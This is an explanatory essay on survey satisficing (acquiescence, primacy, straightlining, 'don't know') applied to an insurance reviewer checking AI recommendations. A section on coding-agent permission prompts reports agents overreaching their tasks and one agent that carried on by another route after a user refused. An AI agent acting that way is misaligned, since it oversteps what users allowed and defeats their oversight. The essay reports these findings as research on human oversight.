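
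Even if the buttons named the decisions, she would still see the recommendation and could copy it by clicking "deny" as easily as by clicking "agree". Better wording can therefore reduce acquiescence without reducing overreliance.

### How often users approve what coding agents ask

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often ask permission before they act. The user allows or refuses each request, much as the reviewer agrees or disagrees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gave a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic interpreted such a high rate as suggesting that many users click reflexively.

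A 97 per cent approval rate could come from users who agree by default, or equally from users who are perfectly vigilant. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 requests are safe and 30 are dangerous. A user who reads every request and makes no mistakes will approve 97 per cent of them, and so will a user who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent at random.

| | Safe requests approved (of 970) | Dangerous requests approved (of 30) | Approval rate |
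|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 970 | 0 | 97% |
| Random clicker | 941 | 29 | 97% |

The overall approval rate is an average of the rates for safe and dangerous requests, weighted by how common each kind is. Nobody can recover the two rates from it without knowing how many requests should have been approved. Anthropic's comparison with plans has the same problem. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which Anthropic read as closer scrutiny, but plans may need changing more often than commands do.

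Measuring vigilance requires planting a request that plainly deserves refusal. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97 per cent. But the testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

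*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote standing rules for what an agent could do, including rules that it should ask first. Users had approved most of the overreach in that condition, 133 of the 148 actions the agent carried out that overstepped its task. The share of such requests that users approved may be lower than 90 per cent, because the 148 exclude every overreaching action that a user refused.

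Users who seem to approve requests carelessly may be unable to judge what they are approving, which is different from acquiescence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 31 of them to requests that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Such a user, like Simon's businessman, cannot reach the best answer by trying harder.

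*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Refusing may also seem pointless. One software practitioner interviewed for the paper refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Other users supervise the agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, which a log of approvals would not show.

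To isolate acquiescence, a software company could use the split-ballot method, asking a random half of users "Allow this command?" and the other half "Block this command?", with "yes" and "no" as the answers to both. If users tend to say yes, they will let fewer commands through under the second wording. The company could then replace "yes" and "no" with buttons marked "run" and "don't run", and plant a few dangerous commands to see whether users catch more of them.

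## Taking the first acceptable option in a list

The second field on the insurance reviewer's screen is a list of reasons. The easiest way to fill it in is to read from the top and choose the first acceptable one. If she often does this, reasons near the top will be overrepresented in the insurer's records. This advantage for early options is a primacy effect, as opposed to a recency effect, which favors late options.

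### Reading a list and hearing one

People tend to favour the first options in a list they read and mostly favour the last options in a list they hear. Krosnick and Alwin attributed both patterns to people thinking hardest about one part of the list and mainly looking for reasons to choose an option there.

A respondent reading a list normally starts at the top and can take as long as she likes over the first option. By the eighth, she is tired and still thinking about the earlier ones, so she comes up with fewer reasons to choose it. In a telephone survey, the interviewer sets the pace. He reads the second option before the respondent has thought much about the first, and usually pauses longest after the last. The respondent therefore thinks most about the last option, which is also still in her short-term memory. Early options in a long spoken list also have some advantage, because people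 tend to store the first few items in long-term memory.

The reviewer reads her list, so the theory predicts primacy. If the tool read the reasons aloud, it would predict recency.

Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, describe a rival account called the cognitive elaboration model. In this model, thinking longer about a plausible reason makes it more attractive, but thinking longer about an implausible one makes its faults more obvious. The two accounts make the same prediction for a list of plausible reasons, but only the cognitive elaboration model predicts that an implausible reason will do worse at the top of a written list than at the bottom.

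Primacy in a written list could arise because people stop at the first acceptable option and never read the rest, or because they read the whole list but give the later options less thought. The difference matters to the insurer because a reviewer who never reaches the eighth reason cannot choose it, even when it is clearly right.

### Thirteen qualities in two orders

Krosnick and Alwin's 1984 experiment closely resembles the reviewer's task. Respondents saw a printed card listing thirteen qualities a child might have, in standard or reversed order.

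| Quality | Place on standard card | Chose it | Place on reversed card | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Considerate | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Good manners fell from the fifth most popular quality to the eleventh when the card listed the qualities in reverse order. The three qualities at the top of the standard card received 37 per cent of all choices, but only 24 per cent when they were listed last. Qualities near the middle of the card moved less, and their popularity changed little. As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

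However, nearly half the respondents chose honesty even when it was eleventh on the card. They must have read at least that far, so many people did not stop at the first three acceptable qualities.

Order also made almost no difference when the same respondents then chose the three least important qualities. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by then the respondents knew the list better and had three fewer items to consider. The reviewer sees her list 60 times a day, so she knows it far better than the respondents knew theirs and may be less sensitive to its order than someone seeing it for the first time.

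### What people look at

In *Eye-Tracking Data*, Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008) recorded the eye movements of people answering a web survey. Participants spent more time looking at the first few options in a list than at the last few. They were also reluctant to look at initially hidden options or to read definitions only a mouse click away. Some people took these shortcuts more than others.

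Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), in *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, describe this experiment as small. They report that about 10 per cent of participants never looked at the last two options in a list of twelve, and that across the questions, 75 to 80 per cent skipped at least one option.

About 90 per cent of participants looked at one or both of the last two options, which suggests that few ignored the end of the list altogether. For most participants, the evidence fits paying less attention to later options better than it fits stopping early. But looking at an option does not prove that someone considered it. Looking time is also ambiguous, because someone who has already chosen the second option may keep looking at it while moving the mouse.

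The finding on hidden options is more worrying for the insurer. If the reviewer's menu shows five reasons and requires scrolling for the rest, the reviewer is less likely to choose the sixth, however well it fits the claim.

### 548 experiments by telephone

Evidence on spoken lists comes from a much larger dataset. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 split-ballot experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, such as whether President Clinton was trustworthy or dangerous, and was asked in two versions that differed only in which option came first. For each experiment, the researchers subtracted the percentage of respondents who chose an option when it came first from the percentage who chose it when it came last.

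The average was a recency effect of 2.19 percentage points. It depended heavily on education.

| Education | Average recency effect | Added effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 2.89 points | 28.05 points |
| High school | 2.62 points | 21.34 points |
| At least some college | 0.57 points | 0.95 points |

The last column gives the predicted increase in the recency effect from the bottom to the top of a difficulty scale. A question at the top would combine the most sentences, the longest sentences and the longest words in the collection, so real questions differed by less. Difficulty increased the effect greatly among people without college education but hardly at all among the others. Krosnick's formula predicts this kind of amplification, and Holbrook and colleagues say they were the first to find it for response order.

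Only 19.2 per cent of the individual experiments found a significant recency effect, and only 1.8 per cent, no more than chance would produce, found a significant primacy effect. But the average sample was 853 people, or about 426 for each order. On a question that divides people evenly, two groups of that size must differ by roughly six percentage points before the difference is significant. Experiments of this size will usually miss an effect of two points, so a single null result is weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

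Other null results are harder to reconcile with satisficing. Holbrook and colleagues expected larger effects among people aged 65 and over, because working memory declines with age, but the average effect was 2.07 points for older people and 2.21 for younger ones. They also acknowledge that McKee McClendon found no link between order effects and question length or difficulty in a 1986 study of two-option questions. Höhne and Lenzner cite earlier studies that found order effects even in short, simple questions, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

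Wording also affected recency, which was weaker when the question seemed complete before the options arrived, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Respondents may start forming an answer after the first sentence and then listen for an option that matches it. That would be a reason to ask the reviewer to explain her decision before showing her the list. But Holbrook and colleagues point out that the weaker effect need not mean better answers. If some careless respondents favoured the first option and others the last, their errors would cancel out in the totals.

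### Rating scales

The reviewer's confidence rating is also a row of options, but these have a natural order. Once she has seen that 1 means "not at all confident" and 7 means "extremely confident", she knows roughly what a 5 means without considering it separately. So if she skips points on the scale, she isn't taking the shortcut she would take by skipping reasons in a list.

A careless answer should do less damage on a rating scale than in a list of reasons. Suppose a user would accept 4, 5 or 6 as a rating of her confidence. If she stops at the first acceptable point, she enters 6 when reading from the top of the scale and 4 when reading from the bottom. Reversing the scale moves her answer by two points, whereas reordering a list of reasons can lead her to pick an unrelated reason instead of "gradual leak".

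Most of the evidence shows that option order has small effects. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* summarises ten earlier studies of agree-disagree and similar scales. In nine of them, reversing the scale changed the average answer by between 0.04 and 0.18 standard deviations, while the other found a shift of 0.66. If the reviewer's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a point. Small effects can still be reliable, and *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* found consistent evidence that option order changed answers to eight questions about satisfaction.

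Höhne and Lenzner used eye tracking to study the effect of reversing a scale. They asked 84 people four questions with six-point scales, which ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" for one group and in the opposite direction for the other. Order effects were fairly small, and more likely when the scale ran down the screen than across it. Participants did not read every point or attend to all of them equally, which the researchers took as support for satisficing. This support is limited, because a careful person can also skip points on an ordered scale. The comparison of layouts is also uncertain, because the vertical scales were used for different questions and always came after the horizontal ones.

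### How steep the effect could be

Suppose the reviewer's list has eight reasons and she follows pure stopping, always taking the first acceptable one. On any file, each reason independently has a 0.5 probability of being acceptable.

She takes the reason in first place on 50 per cent of files. To take the second, she must reject the first and accept the second, which happens on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of files. The third place gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent. In general, if p is the probability that a reason is acceptable, place k receives a share of

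(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

The top three places receive 87.5 per cent of her choices, leaving 12.5 per cent for the other five. A stricter reviewer, or a list of more specific reasons, would lower p and make the decline more gradual. With p = 0.2, the first three places receive 20, 16 and 12.8 per cent.

The insurer could not conclude from such a pattern in its existing records that reviewers were satisficing, because careful reviewers might produce the same figures if the designers had put the most common reasons at the top of the list.

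Randomizing the order separates the two explanations, because every reason then appears equally often in every place. If her entries depend only on the file, each of the eight places should receive 12.5 per cent of them, even if one reason is far more common than the others. If she always takes the first acceptable reason, the top place should still receive 50 per cent. If she does some of each, its share should fall in between. For example, 20 per cent would fit a reviewer who takes the first acceptable reason on a fifth of her files and chooses carefully on the rest, since 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 20.

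### Why randomizing does not repair the records

Holbrook and colleagues recommend that survey organizations routinely vary the order of options and observe that most do not. Varying the order prevents any one option from always having the advantage, but it does not make careless answers more careful.

Suppose a reviewer must choose one of two listed reasons, "gradual leak" or "documentation incomplete", for each of 100 files. Either reason would be accepted on every file, but "gradual leak" is the better one on 80 files and "documentation incomplete" is better on the other 20. The reviewer chooses carefully on half of each group and takes whichever reason is listed first on the other half.

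| Order of the list | "Gradual leak" entries | "Documentation incomplete" entries | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Documentation incomplete" first | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| "Gradual leak" first | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Random | 65 | 35 | 25 |

The correct totals are 80 and 20. Randomizing the order gives 65 and 35, halfway between the results of the two fixed orders, and a quarter of the entries are still wrong. Always listing the more common reason first produces fewer wrong entries. An insurer that wants as few errors as possible might therefore prefer that fixed order, although the totals would exaggerate how common the first reason is, and the insurer could not tell how often reviewers take the first option.

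Random ordering does let the insurer correct the totals. "Gradual leak" gets 40 per cent of entries when it comes second, and "documentation incomplete" gets 10 per cent when it does. In this example nobody chooses the second reason carelessly, so these entries are all careful choices, and their ratio of four to one gives the true split of 80 to 20. The insurer would still not know which individual entries were wrong.

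### Testing the prediction from logs

The satisficing model predicts that the reviewer will overuse the reasons at the top of her list, and that the recorded reasons will change when the insurer reorders it. The same should hold for the lists in hospital software from which clinicians choose a reason for dismissing an alert. The size of the effect at a claims desk is hard to guess. Answers chosen from the printed card of thirteen qualities shifted by up to 17 points, while those of college-educated people choosing between two spoken options shifted by less than one point.

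To measure primacy, the insurer needs software that shuffles the eight reasons on each file and records the order shown and the reviewer's choice. If order makes no difference, she should choose the top reason about 150 times over twenty working days, or 1,200 files. Chance alone would rarely take that count below 128 or above 172, so a count of 200 would be clear evidence of primacy.

If the list changed on a known date, the insurer could use older logs to check whether a reason became more common after it moved to the top. The claims themselves may also have changed, though. For example, if the insurer introduced the new list in November, frozen pipes might explain a rise in "sudden leak".

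Shuffling also disrupts the habit of choosing a reason by its position, which survey respondents don't have time to form. A reviewer who has used the same list for a year may know that "cause of loss misclassified" is third and click there without looking. After the change, she would record the wrong reason even if she had thought carefully about the claim. These mistakes should produce a peak at third place, whereas taking the first acceptable reason should produce a steady decline from the top. The insurer could exclude the first week or two from its count while reviewers get used to reading the list again.

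## Giving the same answer to every item

Straightlining means giving the same or nearly the same answer to every item in a series. The reviewer's third field, her confidence rating, uses the same scale from 1 to 7 on every file, so she can pick a number in the morning and enter it all day. A 5 looks plausible on any claim, whereas a reason that fitted the last claim may be plainly wrong for the next one.

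Krosnick and Alwin looked for this shortcut in the 1980 General Social Survey, in which 468 people rated the importance of thirteen qualities in children on the same five-point scale. They expected satisficing respondents to pick one point on the scale and rate everything there, probably near the top, since all the qualities were desirable. They found that 9.8 per cent of respondents gave all thirteen qualities the same rating, and another 10.9 per cent gave the same rating to all but one or two.

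### Grids and single items

Web surveys often present ratings in a grid, with items in rows and scale points in columns. A respondent can give every item the same rating by clicking straight down one column. If each item has its own screen, she has to find her chosen point again each time, though this takes little effort once she knows where it is.

*Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining* (Reuning and Plutzer, 2020) summarises the evidence on layout, citing *Straightlining* (Kim, Dykema and colleagues, 2019). People straightline more in grids, but some still do it when the same kind of items appear one at a time. They also straightline more when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions. Whether the form is on paper or on a screen seems to matter less. The survey centre UWSC's summary of two studies, *New Findings Suggest Straightlining Behavior is Stable across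 Mail and Web Forms*, reports no significant difference between mail and web on any measure of straightlining.

The reviewer rates one item at a time and reads a whole file between ratings, which should make straightlining less tempting than in a grid. But she works without an interviewer, and the scale is always in the same place on her screen.

The insurer could test the effect of layout by having a random half of its reviewers rate each file as they close it, while the other half rate ten files together in a table. If the table led to more identical ratings, it might have made reviewers careless, or it might have helped careful reviewers rate similar files consistently by showing them side by side. The insurer would also need to check which layout's ratings better predicted mistakes.

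### Four ways to measure sameness

Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard way to measure straightlining. Four common measures give these results for two sets of five confidence ratings:

| Measure | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 2, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers identical? | Yes | No |
| Longest run of identical answers | 5 | 1 |
| Within-person standard deviation | 0 | 1.14 |
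| 1 − Σp² | 0 | 0.72 |

The standard deviation measures how far a person's ratings spread around their average. The second set of ratings has an average of 3.6, and the squared distances from it add up to 5.2. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of ratings) and taking the square root gives 1.14. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, counted students as straightlining only if their standard deviation was zero across a whole block of items.

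In the last measure, p is the share of answers at each point of the scale. The second set has two-fifths of its answers at 4 and one-fifth each at 2, 3 and 5, so the index is 1 − (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.72. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the set, with replacement, will differ.

The standard deviation and the index can give opposite results when comparing how much two people differentiate. Ratings of 1, 7, 1, 7 have a standard deviation of 3.46 and an index of 0.5, while 2, 3, 4, 5 have a standard deviation of 1.29 and an index of 0.75. The first person uses only the two ends of the scale, while the second makes finer distinctions. Krosnick and Alwin's finding that parents took no more care than people without children came from the variance (the square of the standard deviation). On the index, parents differentiated significantly less, scoring 0.43 compared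 with 0.48 for people without children.

Neither measure depends on the order of the answers. A reviewer who enters 4 for five files and then 5 for the next five has the same index as one who alternates between 4 and 5, but her longest run of identical answers is five and the other reviewer's is one. Runs are useful when someone starts carefully and gives up partway. In *Assessing Survey Satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2021) checked every stretch of ten consecutive items in a 25-item questionnaire for identical answers.

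### How common it is and how much it distorts

Estimates of straightlining range from 1 per cent of respondents to 16 per cent, partly because researchers apply different tests to different questions.

| Source and respondents | Test | Share who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Barge and Gehlbach, students in Lithuania | Whole block identical | 1–2.5% |
| Barge and Gehlbach, students at a US university | Whole block identical | 2–5% |
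| Vriesema and Gehlbach, Californian pupils | Any 10 of 25 in a row identical | 5.4% |
| Krosnick and Alwin, US adults | All 13 identical | 9.8% |
| Reuning and Plutzer, older Americans | All 5 identical | 16.4% |

(For Barge and Gehlbach's students, the lower figure is for the first block of the questionnaire and the higher one for the last.)

The American students in Barge and Gehlbach's study received $15, or a $20 donation in their name, for reaching the end of the survey. They skipped items, rushed and straightlined more than the unpaid Lithuanian students, but quit early less often. Barge and Gehlbach suggest that compulsory surveys might have similar effects. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the American survey was more than three times as long. Still, the insurance reviewer can't skip the confidence field or abandon the form, so repeating a number is one of the few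 shortcuts she has left.

Vriesema and Gehlbach measured how much straightlining distorts results in a survey of 409,721 Californian pupils, nearly all in grades 3 to 12. The survey asked about four subjects, including self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do well at school) and awareness of other people's feelings and views. Pupils who straightlined gave the same answer to almost 13 items in a row on average. They chose the option furthest to the right in 46 per cent of these runs and the middle option in 30 per cent.

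Vriesema and Gehlbach predicted that straightlining would change the average scores, and it did, but by only 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations. The largest change was in self-efficacy, which averaged 3.53 out of 5 with everyone included and 3.49 without the pupils who straightlined. Differences between boys and girls hardly changed either.

The distortion was small because few pupils straightlined, even though their answers were quite different from the others'. They made up 5.38 per cent of the sample and raised its average by 0.04 points, so their own average must have been roughly 4.2, about 0.74 points above everyone else's (0.04 / 0.0538). If half the sample had straightlined, the overall average would have risen by 0.37 points.

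Straightlining can do more damage to measures of how answers relate to one another. Researchers often judge a set of related questions by its reliability, a number that rises towards 1 as people answer the questions more consistently. Someone who enters 4 every time is perfectly consistent, so careless answers can make a questionnaire look more reliable. Barge and Gehlbach scored students on straightlining, rushing, skipping and quitting. On one set of 17 questions, reliability was 0.90 among students who did none of these things and 0.97 among those with the worst scores. Removing the straightliners from the worst-scoring group lowered its reliability to 0.92. These two groups are extremes, so the effect on a whole sample would usually be smaller.

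Krosnick and Alwin reported a much larger effect on a correlation. When researchers make parents rank qualities by importance, those who value self-direction more tend to value conformity less. In the 1980 ratings, the correlation between the two values was only −0.12. Krosnick and Alwin dropped respondents in stages, starting with those who had rated all thirteen qualities the same and ending with everyone who had rated at least eight the same. The correlation strengthened to −0.47, and they concluded that satisficing had hidden the true relationship.

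There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, dropping the people who had rated all thirteen qualities the same changed the correlation only from −0.121 to −0.123, so nearly all the change came from dropping people who had made some distinctions. Second, dropping people whose ratings are similar can create a negative correlation by itself. Suppose people rate each of two qualities 4 or 5, and the four possible pairs of ratings are equally common, so the ratings are uncorrelated. If a researcher drops everyone who gave both qualities the same rating, everyone left rated one quality 4 and the other 5. The correlation is now −1, although every answer was sincere. Krosnick and Alwin ruled out a different statistical explanation, but their check does not address this one.

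### When identical answers are true

A teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. Reuning and Plutzer call it valid straightlining when a person reads carefully and truthfully gives the same answer to every item. They argue that researchers make a logical error when they treat every straightliner as careless, because carelessness is only one possible cause.

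To find out how often careful people would straightline, they simulated 1,000 people answering five positively worded statements about satisfaction with life. Each person has a true level of satisfaction, η, which varies across people with a standard deviation of 1. For each statement, the program multiplies η by 0.8, which represents how closely the statement reflects satisfaction, and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7. It then converts the result into one of six answers, with anything above 1 becoming "strongly agree".

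A very satisfied person with η = 2 has a score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on each statement before the error is added, so she strongly agrees unless the error is below −0.6. The chance of strongly agreeing is about 80.4 per cent for one statement and 0.804⁵, or about 34 per cent, for all five. If the statements are better written, so that the multiplier is 0.9 and the error's standard deviation is 0.5, these chances rise to about 94.5 and 75 per cent. Better statements therefore make people who read them carefully more likely to give the same answer to every one.

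Across the whole simulated sample, 7.28 per cent straightlined with the original statements and 16.29 per cent with the better ones. The second figure almost equals the 16.4 per cent who straightlined in the real survey that Reuning and Plutzer based the simulation on. They infer that a researcher who deleted these respondents might unknowingly delete mostly careful people.

The match is less persuasive than it looks. They say the original settings resemble the real questions more closely than the better-matching ones do, and the original settings explain less than half of the real straightlining. Careless respondents may account for much of the rest.

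Deleting straightliners can still distort results. In the simulation, where everyone answered carefully, deleting them shrank the estimated effect of discrimination on life satisfaction by 13 per cent with the original statements and by 24 per cent with the better ones. Most of the deleted people were very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and their data contained much of the information about what makes the two groups differ.

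If careful people also straightline, a change that makes respondents more careful may not reduce straightlining. This may partly explain why the studies Roberts and colleagues reviewed were evenly split on whether straightlining fits satisficing theory.

Reversed statements help to separate valid straightlining from careless straightlining. A person who strongly agrees that her life is close to ideal should disagree that she would change almost everything about it. When Reuning and Plutzer reversed one of the five statements, valid straightlining fell from 7.28 to 0.14 per cent. Nearly anyone who still gave five identical answers would then be careless.

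Reversing a statement does not change the answer of someone who sincerely chooses the middle of the scale, because the middle is the same in both directions. In a version of Reuning and Plutzer's simulation with a neutral option and well-written statements, about 4 per cent of careful people chose the neutral option every time, however many statements were reversed. Vriesema and Gehlbach relied on reversed items and changes of subject to rule out sincere runs of identical answers among the Californian pupils. But pupils had chosen the middle option in 30 per cent of the runs, and some of those may have been sincere.

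Researchers can also look for separate signs of carelessness, such as failing to follow an instruction placed inside a grid ("choose 'disagree' on this line"). *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* reports that people who fail these checks straightline more throughout a survey, answer faster, and contradict themselves more. This is good evidence that some straightlining is careless, though a person can fail one check and answer the next question properly.

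### A confidence rating that stops moving

The satisficing model predicts that the reviewer's confidence ratings will settle on one value and stop tracking how hard the file is or whether her decision was right. (She might repeat one reason or one written justification in the same way.)

An insurer cannot easily reverse a confidence rating. Asking "How sure are you?" on some files and "How doubtful are you?" on others would expose a reviewer who always enters 6, but it would also catch careful reviewers who misread the question. The insurer can use known differences between files instead. For example, it could ask senior staff to mark some files as easy, because the policy settles them, and others as hard, because the documents conflict. Suppose three reviewers rate the same five files:

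| | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard | Index | Average, easy | Average, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.56 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.48 | 6 | 3 |

B's ratings vary more than C's by the index, but they are no more useful than A's for identifying hard files. If the insurer sends every file rated 3 or lower to a second reader, C's two hard files are read again, but none of A's or B's files are. The small distortions in the Californian averages therefore should not reassure the insurer much, because it uses each rating to decide what happens to a particular claim.

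The insurer could also recheck a sample of decisions and compare each reviewer's average confidence when she was right and when she was wrong. Reviewer A's average would be 5 in both cases. This comparison is harder to interpret than the comparison of confidence with difficulty, because a reviewer who thinks about every rating may still not know when she has made a mistake.

A may be careful and still give every file the same rating. She might work on each file until her confidence reaches 5, in which case her ratings are true and harder files should take her longer. If she spends twelve minutes on hard files and four on easy ones, she may well be working this way. If she spends four minutes on every file, the insurer has a much stronger reason to think that she enters 5 by habit.

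## Escaping into "don't know" and the middle of the scale

Agreeing, picking the top reason and repeating a number all produce something that looks like a judgment. Someone who wants to avoid judging can also say "don't know" or choose the middle of a scale, which commits them to very little. The insurance reviewer has no "don't know" button, but if her list of reasons ends with "other", her text box accepts "not applicable" and her confidence scale has a 4 in the middle, she could give those three answers for any claim.

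A "don't know" may be an honest report that a person has no view, or a way to avoid forming one. The insurer would like to keep the honest ones, because they mark files that need a second look, and discourage the rest. Most of the relevant studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed linked "don't know" to satisficing. However, honest people should also say "don't know" more often on hard questions, so a link with difficulty is not enough to show satisficing.

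### How people decide that they don't know

Krosnick and Presser describe a two-step account of this decision, which they credit to the psychologist Donald Norman. A person first searches her memory for anything about the subject. If she finds nothing, she can say "don't know" at once. If she finds something, she has to retrieve it and decide whether it is enough to base an opinion on, so a "don't know" at this point comes more slowly.

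If the reviewer has never handled marine insurance and gets a claim for a damaged yacht, she knows almost immediately that she has no view. On the ceiling claim, she remembers plenty about leaks and decides only after some thought that she can't form a view from the burst joint and the brown rings.

A strong satisficer skips both steps, so she also answers quickly. The insurer therefore can't treat a fast "other" as proof of laziness, although a reviewer with documents in front of her has less excuse for one than a survey respondent does. A slow "other" is better evidence that the reviewer answered honestly.

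People also say "don't know" for reasons other than ignorance or laziness. In *Latent Class Analysis of Survey Questions That Include Don't Know Responses*, Feick (1989) built statistical models that allow for people who are torn, people who misunderstand the question, and people whose position is so close to the dividing line between answers that neither fits.

### Opinions that people have but don't give

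If people use "don't know" to avoid work, many of them should have opinions when researchers remove the option. Gilljam and Granberg tested this in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* (1993), using a Swedish survey on nuclear power. On a question that offered "don't know", 15 per cent chose it, but only 3 and 4 per cent gave no opinion on two later questions that did not offer it. At least 11 of every 15 people who had said "don't know" therefore expressed an opinion on each later question, and those opinions helped to predict how they voted.

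This is good evidence that some of the opinions were real, but not that all of them were. Suppose 60 of 100 such people hold firm views that always match their votes, while the other 40 choose a side at random. About 80 of the 100 answers will match the votes, because about half of the random answers match by chance.

Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. The "no opinion" option appealed most to people with less education, people who put little effort into answering, and people who answered in secret rather than aloud. More people also chose it late in the interview. Less educated people may know less about the issues, but ignorance should not increase as an interview goes on, so the effects of effort and position are stronger evidence of satisficing than the effect of education.

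They then checked whether omitting the option made the answers worse. If it had forced many people to guess, answers should have become less consistent when the researchers repeated the questions later and less sensitive to deliberate changes in a question, but neither happened. Many survey organisations now leave "don't know" out of opinion questions, partly because of this study.

### Opinions that people invent

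Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) begin *Estimating public opinion from surveys* with a complaint from one of their respondents, who had answered "don't know" to a question about the American estate tax, then met the question again a few pages later without that option. The respondent had learned nothing in between, and asked the researchers to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

Their experiment, which they ran online in late 2022, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half saw a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip any question, and the researchers had told them so in advance. People without the option skipped 10 questions out of 19,240. People with it said "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, or about 15 per cent of the time. Permission to leave a question blank is evidently not an exit that people use, at least on this kind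 of panel. (Forced answering, a setting that stops people from going on until they answer, removes even that permission.)

Respondents chose "don't know" 38.5 per cent of the time for the estate tax and 20 per cent for a capital gains tax cut, compared with roughly 6 to 13 per cent for the other six policies. People who did badly on a short political quiz chose it about twice as often as people who did well. These patterns are consistent with both honest answering and satisficing.

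To separate them, Elkjær and Wlezien looked at what happened to the balance of opinion. If people who say "don't know" merely want to save effort, and their hidden views resemble everyone else's, removing the option should leave the balance unchanged. If they have no views and guess, removing it should pull the result toward an even split. With support of s among people who have a view, and a share g who toss a coin, measured support is

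(1 − g) × s + g × 0.5

If 70 per cent of people with views support a policy, and 20 per cent of respondents guess and split evenly, measured support will be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent.

Across all eight policies, the shift toward an even split was about one percentage point and not statistically significant, which fits the satisficing account. Among the 18 per cent of respondents who got at most one quiz answer right, omitting "don't know" moved support by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill and 7.2 points on abortion. Well-informed respondents barely moved on either. But on three of the eight policies, even poorly informed respondents did not shift in the predicted direction.

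The estate tax produced the biggest shift. About 49 per cent of poorly informed people wanted to keep the tax when they had no "don't know" option, compared with only 39 per cent of those who gave an opinion when they had one. Random guessing alone is unlikely to explain this, because about 91 per cent of the group would have had to guess to raise 39 per cent to 49 (0.09 × 39 + 0.91 × 50 ≈ 49), and far fewer respondents than that chose "don't know" overall. Chance variation may have inflated the shift. But people without a view may also have leaned towards keeping the tax, and Elkjær and Wlezien allow that some of them may have followed a simple cue instead of guessing at random.

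That possibility matters on a claims desk, where the obvious cue is the AI recommendation. A reviewer's random guesses would partly cancel out in the monthly totals, but guesses that copy the tool would shift the totals toward its recommendations and look like independent confirmation that the tool was right.

Elkjær and Wlezien also asked people how sure they were of their answers. Those who gave an opinion when they could have said "don't know" were surer than people without that option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien count this against satisficing theory, in which confidence plays little part. That objection seems weak, because people with half-formed opinions have more work to do before they can answer. If they choose "don't know" to avoid that work, the people who still give an opinion will be surer on average, just as they would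 be if those who chose "don't know" had no opinion at all.

The same doubt applies to *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (Graham, 2021), which compared 161 questions from 11 surveys. The percentage of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation across questions in how confident the other respondents were. A difficult question could both lower confidence and tempt people to avoid the work of answering.

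Market researchers have found clearer cases of honest ignorance. Someone who has never heard of a restaurant cannot judge whether its food is fresh, however hard they think. Dolnicar and Grün (2014), in *Including don't know answer options in brand image surveys improves data quality*, tested several answer formats on about 2,000 people and concluded that respondents used "don't know" mainly when they really could not answer. In an earlier experiment on fast-food restaurants, Dolnicar and Rossiter (2009), in *Not offering don't know options in brand image surveys contaminates data*, estimated that omitting the option contaminated almost 20 per cent of the data on the less familiar restaurant.

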